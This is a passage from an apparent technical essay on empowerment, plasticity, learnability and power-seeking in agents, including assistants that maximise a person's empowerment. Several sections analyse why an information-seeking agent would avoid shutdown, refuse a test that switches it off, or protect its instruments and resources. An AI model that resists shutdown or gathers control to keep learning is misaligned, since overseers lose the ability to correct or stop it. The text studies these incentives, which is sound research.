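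Biehl and colleagues also include predictive information, the mutual information between the next few sensor readings and those that follow them. Two successive readings share 3 bits in the archive and none in the static room, so this objective favours the archive, as an objective that rewarded learning would. But predictive information can also be high when the agent has nothing left to learn. If a screen shows every random pattern twice before it draws a new one, the first showing of each pattern still shares 3 bits with the second after the agent has learned this rule.

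### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

Abel and colleagues measure the influence of the world on an agent by its effect on what the agent does. They call this plasticity and define it as the directed information from observations to actions. If the agent acts first in each step, this is

I(O→A) = Σ I(O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁,…,Aᵢ₋₁)

summed over the steps i. This is the formula for the flow from actions to observations with the two sequences exchanged, except that only earlier observations can influence an action. An agent that follows a fixed sequence, or always acts with the same probabilities, has no plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is positive exactly when some observation influences some action. Their full definition also allows different time windows for the observations and the actions, and takes the maximum over a set of possible environments.

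In this framework, the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity. This symmetry holds because the agent and the environment have the same form. An agent is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, possibly with some randomness, and an environment is a rule that turns the history into the next observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns one definition into the other.

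In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, for example, each player is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. With more chips, Bob can make more bets, which gives him more ways to influence what Alice does. In the static room, the buttons don't affect the screen, so the room has no plasticity and, by the same mirror relation, no agent in it can have any empowerment.

The conservation law for directed information then sets a limit, because the two flows add up to the information that the sequences share, and this can't exceed the entropy of either one. Over the same n steps, with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations, it follows that

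empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of n log₂|A| and n log₂|O|

With eight buttons and eight patterns, the limit for five steps is 15 bits. An agent that presses buttons at random in the workshop reaches this limit with empowerment alone, because its choices determine everything it sees and don't depend on what it has seen. The agent that copies each pattern in the static room has no empowerment. Its plasticity is 12 bits rather than 15 because its first action comes before the first pattern.

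Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In room i, the lever works with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on. The mouse has no control over the lamp in the leftmost room and full control in the rightmost. They conclude that plasticity is highest at the left end and empowerment at the right, with a gradual transition in between. They also consider a coin whose bias drifts. A mouse that always stays at the far right can learn nothing about the drift, while one at the far left sees the result of every toss.

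The drifting coin matters to the example because the leftmost room is otherwise small and static. If the mouse knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing by watching the lamp. It can still have high plasticity there by reacting to the lamp, for instance by turning left whenever the lamp is on.

To give the mouse something to learn, suppose the coin turns the lamp on either 90% or 10% of the time, and the mouse considers both equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace each lever with a two-way switch, which the mouse sets at random. The three-way split then gives these values, in bits, for the first observation:

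| Room | Control | Learning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left, switch never works | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Middle, switch works half the time | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Far right, switch always works | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Going from left to right, the mouse gains control and loses the chance to learn, as Abel and colleagues describe. But the sum of control and learning drops to 0.36 bits in the middle room, less than at either end, because the mouse can't tell whether the switch or the coin set the lamp.

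### What the bound leaves open

The limit on the sum does not force an agent to choose between learning and control, partly because it applies only to actions and observations over the same intervals. The mouse can watch the coin at the far left for an hour, then walk to the far right without forgetting what it learned. Abel and colleagues note that the tension may ease when the intervals change, so an agent could alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment.

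The "empowerment" in the bound also differs from the original capacity because it measures how much an agent's actual behaviour affects what it observes. An agent that always presses the same button in the workshop therefore scores zero.

The distinction is important for interpreting *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026), which introduced the first method for maximising plasticity. The smallest test had two states and two actions. In one state the agent's action determined what happened next, and in the other the agent had no control. The method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and zero empowerment. Lucas and Precup prove that an agent of this kind can always do best with a deterministic policy, which assigns a definite action to each situation. Anyone who knows such a policy and sees what the agent sees can predict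 its next action, so the action conveys no further information about the future. The zero therefore reflects how predictably the agent behaved, even though it could still have controlled what happened next in the first state.

Lucas and Precup's largest test resembled the corridor with four rooms. The agent could cross one bridge to a room where every action took it to a random cell, or another bridge to a room where it could move freely. If it missed both, it fell into a river that carried it to the end of the episode. The agent headed for the random room, whereas an empowerment maximiser would have preferred the room where it could move freely. An agent that seeks information would have had no reason to prefer either room, because the method assumes the agent already knows exactly how the world works and so has nothing to learn.

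Plasticity measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. This is different from gaining knowledge, and either can occur without the other. A thermostat responds to every change in temperature without accumulating knowledge. An agent that reads the code in the archive but doesn't change its behavior gains 3 bits of information without any plasticity. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) makes a similar point and recommends reporting plasticity together with a direct measure of learning, such as how much the agent's internal parameters have changed. Abel and colleagues also suggest a version of plasticity that measures the influence of observations on an agent's policy or memory instead of its actions.

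Plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. The agent's earlier actions already determine everything it has observed, so the observations add no information about its next action. Abel and colleagues admit that this looks puzzling, but they argue that the agent had nothing to react to, because such an environment could not have unfolded differently. They add that the environment may still seem unpredictable to an agent with limited memory that has forgotten part of what happened.

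An archive whose code is 101 is deterministic in this sense. Suppose an agent reads the code and from then on presses only the matching button. Its behaviour depends entirely on what it saw, but its plasticity is zero because the screen could not have shown anything else. Measuring the effect on the agent's memory instead would also give zero, because a constant screen has no entropy. One gets the 3 bits only by averaging over all eight codes that the agent considered possible before it looked, as the formula for expected information gain does.

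## Whether valuing future learning amounts to keeping options open

Learning and control are completely separate in the archive and the workshop, but in most places an agent gets some of both. Researchers disagree about how closely they are linked. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, argue that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world necessarily gains empowerment, and that gaining empowerment also makes its model more accurate. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats learning and empowerment as alternative motives, where one kind of agent looks for regions it can control and another looks for observations that improve its model. If the two motives were equivalent, an agent built only to learn would also gather control, and Omohundro's warnings would fully apply to it.

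### A panel with unknown wiring

A second workshop also has eight buttons and a panel with eight positions. Each button always sets the same position, and no two buttons set the same one. The agent knows this, but it doesn't know which button sets which position. It considers all 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible wirings equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits.

The first press can set any of eight positions, so the agent gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits by seeing which one appears. The next new button can set any of the remaining seven, so pressing it gives 2.81 bits, and so on. After seven presses only one position is left for the last button, so pressing it reveals nothing.

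The agent's control grows at the same time. Before the first press, all eight buttons look alike to the agent, so its choice of button doesn't help it predict the panel. Its one-step empowerment, calculated from its own beliefs, is zero. Once it has tried k buttons, it can set any of k positions on purpose, or press an untried button and get one of the others. It can't choose which, so the untried buttons together count as one option. The agent therefore has k + 1 options and an empowerment of log₂(k + 1) bits.

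| Buttons tried | Information from the next new button (bits) | One-step empowerment (bits) | Chance of setting a chosen position in one press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 1 | 2/8 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 2 | 4/8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.32 | 5/8 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 6/8 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.81 | 7/8 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 8/8 |

The two columns in bits contain the same numbers in opposite order. The first press yields 3 bits of information and adds 1 bit of control, while the seventh yields 1 bit of information and adds 0.19 bits of control. In total, the agent learns 15.3 bits and gains 3 bits of control.

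An observer who knew the wiring would put the agent's empowerment at 3 bits from the start, so learning creates control here only if one calculates empowerment from what the agent knows. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate it from the observations that an agent anticipates. Their test case is a T-shaped maze where one arm leads to cheese and the other to a shock, and a cue shows which is which. If the agent thinks both arrangements are equally likely, it has no control over whether it gets the cheese or the shock. A reliable cue gives it 1 bit of information and therefore 1 bit of control. Wilson and colleagues argue that exploration increases empowerment, which makes more exploration possible.

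An empowerment maximiser has a reason to press an untried button only if its calculation takes into account what it will learn from the press. Biehl and colleagues' formula for the empowerment that follows a plan averages over everything the plan might reveal before calculating empowerment. It gives zero for a first press, because it treats the agent as if it never looks at the panel and so learns nothing about the button. Calculating the empowerment after each possible reading and then averaging gives 1 bit.

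A long horizon with feedback changes the result again. The agent can reach any position within eight steps by pressing new buttons until that position appears and then repeating the button that worked. If only the final reading counts, its eight-step closed-loop empowerment is 3 bits before it has pressed anything, so an agent that maximises this quantity gains nothing by learning the wiring in advance.

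For the first seven presses, then, an information seeker and an agent that maximises one-step empowerment while anticipating its own learning have reason to do the same thing. After that, the information seeker scores the workshop at zero, the same as the off room, so it has no reason to stay. The empowerment maximiser has good reason never to leave, because it still has 3 bits of empowerment there at every step.

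### How learning adds options

Tarsney shows that agents with ordinary goals have a general reason to learn. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries available to it, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by some strategy. In his simplest sense of power, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position that gives more power.

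In a stricter sense, the smaller set must lie in the interior of the larger one, so that the agent can improve on its old lotteries in every direction. Practically every agent with any preferences will then choose the larger set, and will even accept a small risk to get it. A looser version swaps outcomes before comparing the sets, much as the power-seeking theorems swap rewards, and guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

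Free information never removes any of the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) available to an agent, because the agent can still act as if it had not received the information. Tarsney relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney argues similarly about survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing.

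Suppose that in the second workshop the final outcome is the panel's position after a single press. At first, every button gives the agent the same lottery, with a 1/8 chance of each position. If somebody then tells it what one button does, it has a 1/4 chance of getting whichever position it wants, by pressing the known button if that sets the right position and an unknown one otherwise. Every agent that cares where the panel ends up is now better off. Although learning never shrinks the set of available lotteries, it doesn't always enlarge it. In the archive, reading the code adds no new lottery over what the screen shows.

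POWER also rises with learning if one calculates it from the best policies the agent knows about. Turner and colleagues proposed this version because ordinary POWER counts everyone as able to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. In their example, an agent can end up in five states, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it learns to reach the three easy states, and would be 5/6 if it learned to reach all five.

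The two versions of POWER can also favour opposite directions. In the same example, the hidden states lie on the right, so ordinary POWER is higher there. But the agent knows how to reach two states on the left and only one on the right, so for now it has more usable power on the left.

Yiu and colleagues go further and say that learning necessarily increases empowerment. They start from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Causal relations are therefore the ones that let actions produce predictable outcomes, which is close to what empowerment measures. This is a good reason to expect causal learning and control to go together.

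Still, an accurate model can also reveal that an agent has less control than it thought. Suppose an agent believes that a switch is equally likely to be perfect or dead, and that if it is dead, the lamp lights at random. The switch then works as intended 75% of the time, which gives an empowerment of 0.19 bits. This rises to 1 bit if the agent discovers that the switch is perfect and falls to zero if it discovers that the switch is dead, for an average of 0.5 bits. Salge and colleagues' result about ignorance implies that free learning never reduces empowerment on average, though it may in a particular case.

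The claim that gaining empowerment leads to a better model is harder to defend. An agent that walks into the first workshop gains 3 bits of control and learns nothing. Yiu and colleagues observe that one can gain empowerment by understanding the world or by changing it, as an engineer does by fitting a car with a pedal. They also say that existing formalisms don't fully capture the link they propose.

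### Why learning needs options

That learning tends to add options gives power-seekers a reason to learn. It doesn't yet give learners a reason to seek power. For that, one needs to know how much an agent can still learn from a given state. Learnability is the largest expected information gain that any plan can obtain from that state within the horizon:

L(s) = max over plans a of I(T;O|a,s)

As before, T stands for the facts the agent is unsure about and O for the observations the plan will yield. If the agent can only press buttons, the second workshop has a learnability of 8.4 bits for a horizon of three steps and 15.3 bits for seven or more. The unread archive has 3 bits, and the first workshop, the static room and the off room have none.

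Suppose that for every plan available from state s, there is a matching plan from state s′ that gives the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the facts turn out to be. Then L(s′) is at least as high as L(s), because the match for the best plan from s reveals just as much. The state s′ may also offer better plans. For an agent with fixed beliefs, losing an option can therefore lower learnability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

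Shutdown is the extreme case because an agent in the off room learns nothing. An information seeker that shuts down loses everything it could still have learned, which in the second workshop is 15.3 bits at the start, 6.9 bits after three presses and 1 bit after six. Suppose somebody offers the agent a one-time test that would yield 5 bits about something else but switch it off afterwards. If it has enough time left to finish the buttons, the agent should refuse after three presses and accept after four, when only 4.6 bits remain. If the offer stays open, it should learn the wiring first and take the test last.

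Working instruments matter for the same reason. A step spent repairing the panel teaches the agent nothing, but it is worthwhile if it saves more information than the agent loses through the delay. Turner and colleagues cite similar behaviour in Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game.

The argument is stronger for an agent that expects questions it can't yet state. Such an agent resembles one that doesn't yet know its later rewards, and both benefit from a position where they can do many things. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in worlds small enough to list every state, empowerment maximisers move to central states from which they can adapt to later reward functions. But which states are central depends on how one measures distance between them, and the geometry of information differs from that of reward. An empowerment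 maximiser might therefore settle in a state less suited to the tasks, and perhaps the questions, that come up.

### Where a learner gives options up

Options with known results add nothing to learnability. Suppose the second workshop gains 24 more buttons, each of which sets a new position, and the agent already knows which button sets which. Once it has also learned the original wiring, its empowerment is 5 bits instead of 3. The amount it can learn is 15.3 bits with or without the extra buttons, so an information seeker would not give up even one useful step to acquire them.

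An information seeker may also destroy options. Suppose the agent can open the panel, which reveals all the wiring at once but permanently breaks the panel. Opening it yields 15.3 bits in one step, while pressing buttons yields the same total over seven steps. An agent with enough time and no discounting is indifferent between the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seven presses are worth only 12.1 bits, so the agent should open the panel. The same is true without discounting if the agent has only three steps, because three presses yield only 8.4 bits. An empowerment maximiser would leave the panel intact in all these cases, unless its horizon was too short to include the loss.

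The agent would spare the panel if it had enough other use for it. Suppose the working panel allows one further experiment once the agent knows the whole wiring, in the step after the seventh press. With the same discount rate, that experiment would have to yield more than 6.7 bits to make pressing the buttons the better plan. So an instrument's remaining use protects it only if that use outweighs what the agent gains by learning faster.

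Tarsney's result also leaves out the drawbacks of gathering information, though he notes that there are almost always some. An experiment may use up money or time, or expose the agent to danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves an extreme version of this. An asymptotically optimal agent has to approach the best possible behaviour in every environment of some large class. To guarantee this, it must try everything infinitely often, since anything it neglects might turn out to be best. It will therefore end up either destroyed or unable to reach any state in which it would be destroyed. A person or an autopilot that could not reach such states would have lost a huge amount of ability. The theorem excludes worlds that promise near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent could stop exploring there.

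An agent that maximises expected information gain is more careful than this, because it accounts for the learning it would lose if it were destroyed. Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids inescapable traps for this reason. But an agent can only account for dangers that its hypotheses include, and it may have to take risks to find out where the dangers are.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared such agents in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and lava. Each agent learned its own model of the world over 10,000 steps. The one that sought information discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. Dying ended only the current attempt, and the agent kept what it had learned, so death was far less of a setback than it would be in a world without restarts. The experiment shows that seeking information can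 be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how an information seeker would behave if it had only one life.

### Whether the power-seeking theorems cover information gain

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover information gain, because it isn't a fixed reward for each state. One can try to get around this by including the agent's beliefs in the state. "In the archive, code unknown" and "in the archive, code known to be 101" are then different states, and the agent gets a reward of 3 bits for moving from the first to the second.

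Even so, we can conclude little about learners from the permutation argument. Most of the reward functions produced by swapping rewards between these enlarged states have nothing to do with learning. Some would reward the agent for staying ignorant, and others for believing that the code is 101 instead of 110. Since the theorem applies only to most of these functions, information gain could be an exception.

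The theorem for extremely patient agents is even less helpful, because it compares only long-run average rewards. An agent with 15.3 bits to learn can average 1.53 bits per step over ten steps, but only 0.0153 over a thousand. The average approaches zero as the number of steps grows, and zero is also the long-run average in the off room. Every policy is therefore optimal by this standard, including immediate shutdown.

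A counting argument may still work if one shuffles the open questions and keeps the rewards fixed. Suppose nine boxes each contain a code. Eight are behind one door and the ninth is behind another, and the agent can open only one door. It knows eight of the codes and which box holds the one it hasn't read. If that box could equally well be any of the nine, then in eight of the nine cases the agent has reason to open the door with eight boxes behind it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which lets one shuffle any parameters that redirect an agent, may well cover this example.

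With this method of counting, the argument against shutdown is stronger than it was for rewards. Some reward functions favour the off room, but no arrangement of the unread code does, since the agent can't read anything there. The preference lasts only until the agent has read the last code, after which the larger room, the smaller room and the off room are all worth the same to it.

### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

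Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue for a much closer connection. They claim that power-seeking follows directly from an agent's drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even when power doesn't immediately increase reward. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of Hutter's AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures. It keeps a mixture ζ of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well.

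Hayashi and Takahashi consider a version of this agent with a penalty for the divergence D(π\*‖ζ), which measures how far the mixture is from the optimal policy π\*. They then derive the equation

variational empowerment = I(actions; outcome) − Σ D(π\*‖ζ)

where the sum runs over the steps of the plan. As the agent learns, its mixture approaches the optimal policy and the divergence shrinks to zero. They conclude that the agent thereby maximises variational empowerment, and that universal AI does so too.

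The equation has the same form as the bound that Mohamed and Rezende used to estimate empowerment, where a poor decoder makes the estimate too low. Improving the decoder makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't increase empowerment itself.

A reward in the first workshop shows the difference. Suppose the agent earns it whenever the panel stands at position five, and that its mixture initially gives each button a probability of 1/8. The optimal policy always presses button five, so the divergence for one step is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After learning, the mixture also always presses button five, so the divergence is zero and variational empowerment has risen by 3 bits. But the agent could always set the panel to any of the eight positions, so its actual empowerment is 3 bits both before and after learning. An agent whose reward is in the off room would also reduce the divergence to zero, but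 would then have no empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi also replace the decoder, which infers actions from their outcomes, with the mixture ζ, which predicts each action from what happened before it. The resulting term measures how closely the agent's model of itself matches the optimal policy. An agent with fixed habits could score very well on this term while having hardly any control over outcomes.

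The remaining term, the mutual information, doesn't support the conclusion. Empowerment doesn't depend on the policy, as Belikov notes, so improving the policy can take an agent to a different state but can't change the empowerment of the state it is in. The mutual information under the agent's actual policy can change, but it is zero for an agent that always presses button five.

Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires seeking out states with more control. This is plausible, but it is the familiar instrumental argument and depends on what the reward is. They also imagine an agent choosing between two regions with equal short-term reward but different amounts of control. As they say, an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more control, but the example doesn't show that AIXI seeks empowerment. AIXI doesn't always seek to reduce its uncertainty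 either, since the simplified version that Aslanides tested never left its corner of the maze.

Even if the derivation fails, learnability supports a weaker version of their warning that the same concerns apply to an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity. Such a scientist needs to survive and keep its instruments for as long as they can help it answer its open questions.

### Rewarding gains in control

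*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an early example of an agent that pursues control and learning together. The agent started with no knowledge of its environment and learned a model as it acted. It used the model to calculate the empowerment of its possible actions and chose between them on that basis. Its empowerment estimates improved as the model did, but its objective was still control.

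*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) directly rewards an agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. In simple grid worlds, the agent still tried to explore everywhere, but it concentrated on areas where it seemed to have more influence and avoided noisy areas and traps that would limit its control.

A simple version of this objective would reward each rise in the one-step empowerment that the agent calculates from its beliefs. In the second workshop, the seven presses would earn 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.19 bits, or 3 bits in total. Reading the archive's code or breaking open the panel would earn nothing, so the agent would learn only what gives it control.

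Whether the agent then stays in the workshop depends on how the objective treats losses of empowerment. If they count as negative gains, the agent loses 3 bits by moving to a place where it has no control. If only improvements count, it has no more reason to stay than an information seeker.

Mantiuk and colleagues tried adding information gain and empowerment together. Their agent that sought only empowerment never died, but it also never left its starting cell. Its model initially predicted the same outcomes for every action, so an unexplored cell would have seemed to offer no control. The agent that maximised the sum explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned how little control it had there. It discovered more states per death than the agent that sought only information. The benefit was smaller when a second type of agent had to learn from images.

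Adding the two scores also gives an agent a reason to stay after it has finished learning. In the second workshop, the total is 3 bits before the first press, 4.3 bits halfway through and 3 bits at the end. Combining the objectives may make exploration safer, but it also gives the agent a lasting preference for control, which a pure information seeker lacks.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to the agent's own model. The inputs of their channel are edits to the model, such as adding or removing a concept, and the outputs are the resulting models. Because two different models may be equally useful, they compare models by which goals the agent achieves when it plans with each. They object to information gain because it rewards an agent for settling a question whether or not the answer changes what it can do. For example, the first button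 and the archive's code are each worth 3 bits of information, but only the button makes a new goal achievable. In their simulations, using empowerment to choose what to represent contributed more to performance on later tasks than the choice of exploration method did.

### Planning a long series of experiments

A planner that maximises the total information it expects to gain from a long series of experiments has reason to protect its laboratory, its funding and its own operation for as long as its open questions depend on them. This reason is strongest at the start, when it has the most left to learn. If it isn't in a hurry, it should leave destructive tests until last, but a deadline or a steep discount rate could lead it to sacrifice an instrument, or even itself, for a quick answer. It has no reason to keep equipment whose every result it can predict, unless the equipment helps with something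 else, so how it treats such equipment can help distinguish it from an empowerment maximiser. If its questions are narrow, it will eventually answer them all and have no further reason to avoid shutdown. A planner with a very broad range of hypotheses might never finish testing them, and for most of its working life it could protect its options almost as closely as an agent that valued control for its own sake.

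## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

An agent that maximises its own empowerment gathers control for itself. A robot can instead calculate a person's empowerment and choose actions that raise it, which keeps the person's options open rather than the robot's.

### From Asimov's laws to a robot that moves blocks

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubted that real robots could apply such rules, because even lawyers argue about what counts as "harm". They proposed three capacities as rough substitutes. The person's empowerment replaces protection from harm, and the robot's empowerment replaces self-preservation. Transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's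 sensors, replaces obedience. It is high when the robot reacts reliably to what the person does, so the person can learn to steer it.

In one simulation, a laser barrier blocked a person's way but could not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood next to the person and got in the way. If the person was far from the barrier, blocking the beam made little difference to their empowerment.

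The three capacities can conflict. Giving the person more control over where the robot goes leaves the robot with less. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues found another conflict in a video game, where a computer-controlled companion used similar measures to choose its moves. The companion avoided the player's line of fire because the player might shoot it. It became less inclined to flee when the researchers had it assume that the player would not kill it.

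Salge and Polani did not present their proposal as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They warned that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet but ignore slow damage, such as the harm that environmental laws aim to prevent by restricting what people can do now.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", turned the idea into a training method. Their assistant's reward is

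R = R₀ + c × E(person)

where R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment. The assistant doesn't have to guess what the person is trying to do. If it controls several doors, it gains nothing by opening one that is too small for the person, or one that leads to the same place as another open door.

They compared this assistant with others that inferred the person's goal from their movements. In a small grid world, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful attempts.

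| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

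The goal-inferring assistants failed when they moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistants no further evidence, so they never corrected the mistake. The empowerment maximiser always succeeded, but it was slower because it cleared paths in general rather than the one the person needed.

Du and colleagues also ran a study in which real people tried to land a simulated spacecraft. Calculating empowerment took too long for this, so they replaced it with the variance of the final states in simulated futures. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed it more often. But variance also rises with noise, so the static room from the corridor example would score highly. The substitute works only if the noise is weak and about the same everywhere.

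*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives a physical example of such help, using two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When each pendulum maximised its own empowerment, neither swung upright if both motors were weak, and if one pendulum was much stronger, it held the weaker one down. When the right-hand pendulum maximised the left-hand one's empowerment instead, the left one reached the top with motors too weak to get it there alone.

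### Do people only want options?

Some writers on AI safety go further than such results and argue that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values, only to empower people. If control helps with almost any goal, it should help people with theirs, including goals they have yet to adopt. A benevolent AI would then differ from a selfish one mainly in whose empowerment it computes. Supporters concede that the two might be hard to tell apart at first, since an AI that aims to empower people also has reason to gather resources for itself.

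The main reply is that people want more than options. Suppose an assistant operates the locks in the corridor with four rooms and maximises a person's future control. It will lock every door except the workshop's, because the person would have no control in the other rooms. Someone who came to read the code in the archive would be unable to get in.

Large influence can also be useless to the person who has it. If a machine scrambled everything a person typed and used the result to set every price in the economy, different keystrokes would have different and enormous effects, so the person's empowerment could be extremely high. But they couldn't work out what to type to get any result they wanted. People may also prefer to limit their own power, for example so that a typing error can't cause a disaster, or so that other people have a say.

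Instrumental convergence only partly supports the original argument. It implies that people will often want more control as a means to other goals. But like Omohundro's chess robot, they have reason to give up control for something they value more, as when they sign a lease or have a child. An assistant that treats their control as the final goal would have reason to stop them.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

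Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, kept the aim of empowering people but measured power by the goals they could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, then derived most of the formulas from explicit axioms. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want, such as all the states in which a lamp is lit. For each candidate goal g, the person's capability in state s is

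C(s,g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ × average of C(s′,g)

where s′ is the next state and the average assumes that the person pursues g. If the world reaches a final state that doesn't satisfy g, the capability is zero. C is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, discounted for delay. The robot does this calculation for every candidate goal without forming a belief about which one the person has.

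Individual power combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

summed over the candidate goals. A person who can choose any of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses puts four outcomes within reach, each with a probability of one half, but it is worth only log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

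The axioms require, among other things, that the names of the goals make no difference, that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, and that power adds up across independent situations. Heitzig and Potham prove that these axioms, together with some more technical conditions, permit only this form. The axioms for C leave more freedom, so the researchers chose the simplest formula that fitted.

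Individual power depends on how people are likely to behave, including their mistakes, whereas empowerment and POWER both assume that people make the best possible use of their options. This affects how many options a robot should offer. Suppose somebody facing two options picks the intended one 88% of the time, and makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model with ζ = 2, it is best to offer this person about six options, but a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

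Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's best policy in the model is to ask once before carrying out an irreversible order. This raises the person's capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, because it adds delay and another chance to make a mistake.

### From attainment to empowerment

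Heitzig later worked with Jaime Ruiz-Serra and Tomáš Gavenčiak on *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which works out how the two measures are related. The link between them is a third quantity. Suppose an observer watches a person without knowing their goal G, and considers N candidate goals equally likely. Let ξ (xi) stand for the course of events, meaning the whole sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is

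I(G;ξ|s) = H(G) − H(G|ξ,s)

or the number of bits that the course of events reveals about which goal the person was pursuing. It can't exceed log₂ N, and it is zero if the person would behave the same way whatever their goal.

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B(s) ≤ I(G;ξ|s) ≤ I(A→ξ|s) ≤ E(s)

In words: attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

The right-hand step holds because E(s), the person's closed-loop empowerment, is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce. Realised influence is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour produces, averaged over the goals they might have. The actual behaviour is one of the behaviours included in the maximum, so realised influence can't be larger than E(s).

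The middle step relies on the fact that a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Realised influence therefore splits into two parts:

I(A→ξ|s) = I(G;ξ|s) + I(A→ξ|G,s)

The last term is the influence that the goal doesn't explain. It is positive if, for example, the person chooses at random between two equally good routes. It is never negative, so goal revelation can't exceed realised influence. If the person's goal determines what they do in every situation, the term is zero and the two are equal.

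The left-hand step turns attainment into information. Suppose no course of events can satisfy two of the candidate goals. The observer can then guess that the person wanted whatever they got. Let p = 2^I(s)/N, which is the average of C^ζ over the candidate goals. The guess is right with at least this probability. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain anyone can remain about something they can guess this well. It gives the floor

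B = log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If p is no better than a blind guess, the floor is zero. For four goals with a capability of 0.9 each and ζ = 1, it is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits.

The floor rises with individual power but is a different quantity. One example is the switch that does the reverse one time in ten, with a lit lamp and a dark one as the goals. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, more than the switch's empowerment of 0.53 bits. The floor is also 0.53 bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal for this switch.

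### Seven useless toggles and a scrambled interface

Any quantity in the chain can be large even when the quantities to its left are small. In the first counterexample, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven toggles unrelated to any of the goals. The robot can enable either the doors or the toggles.

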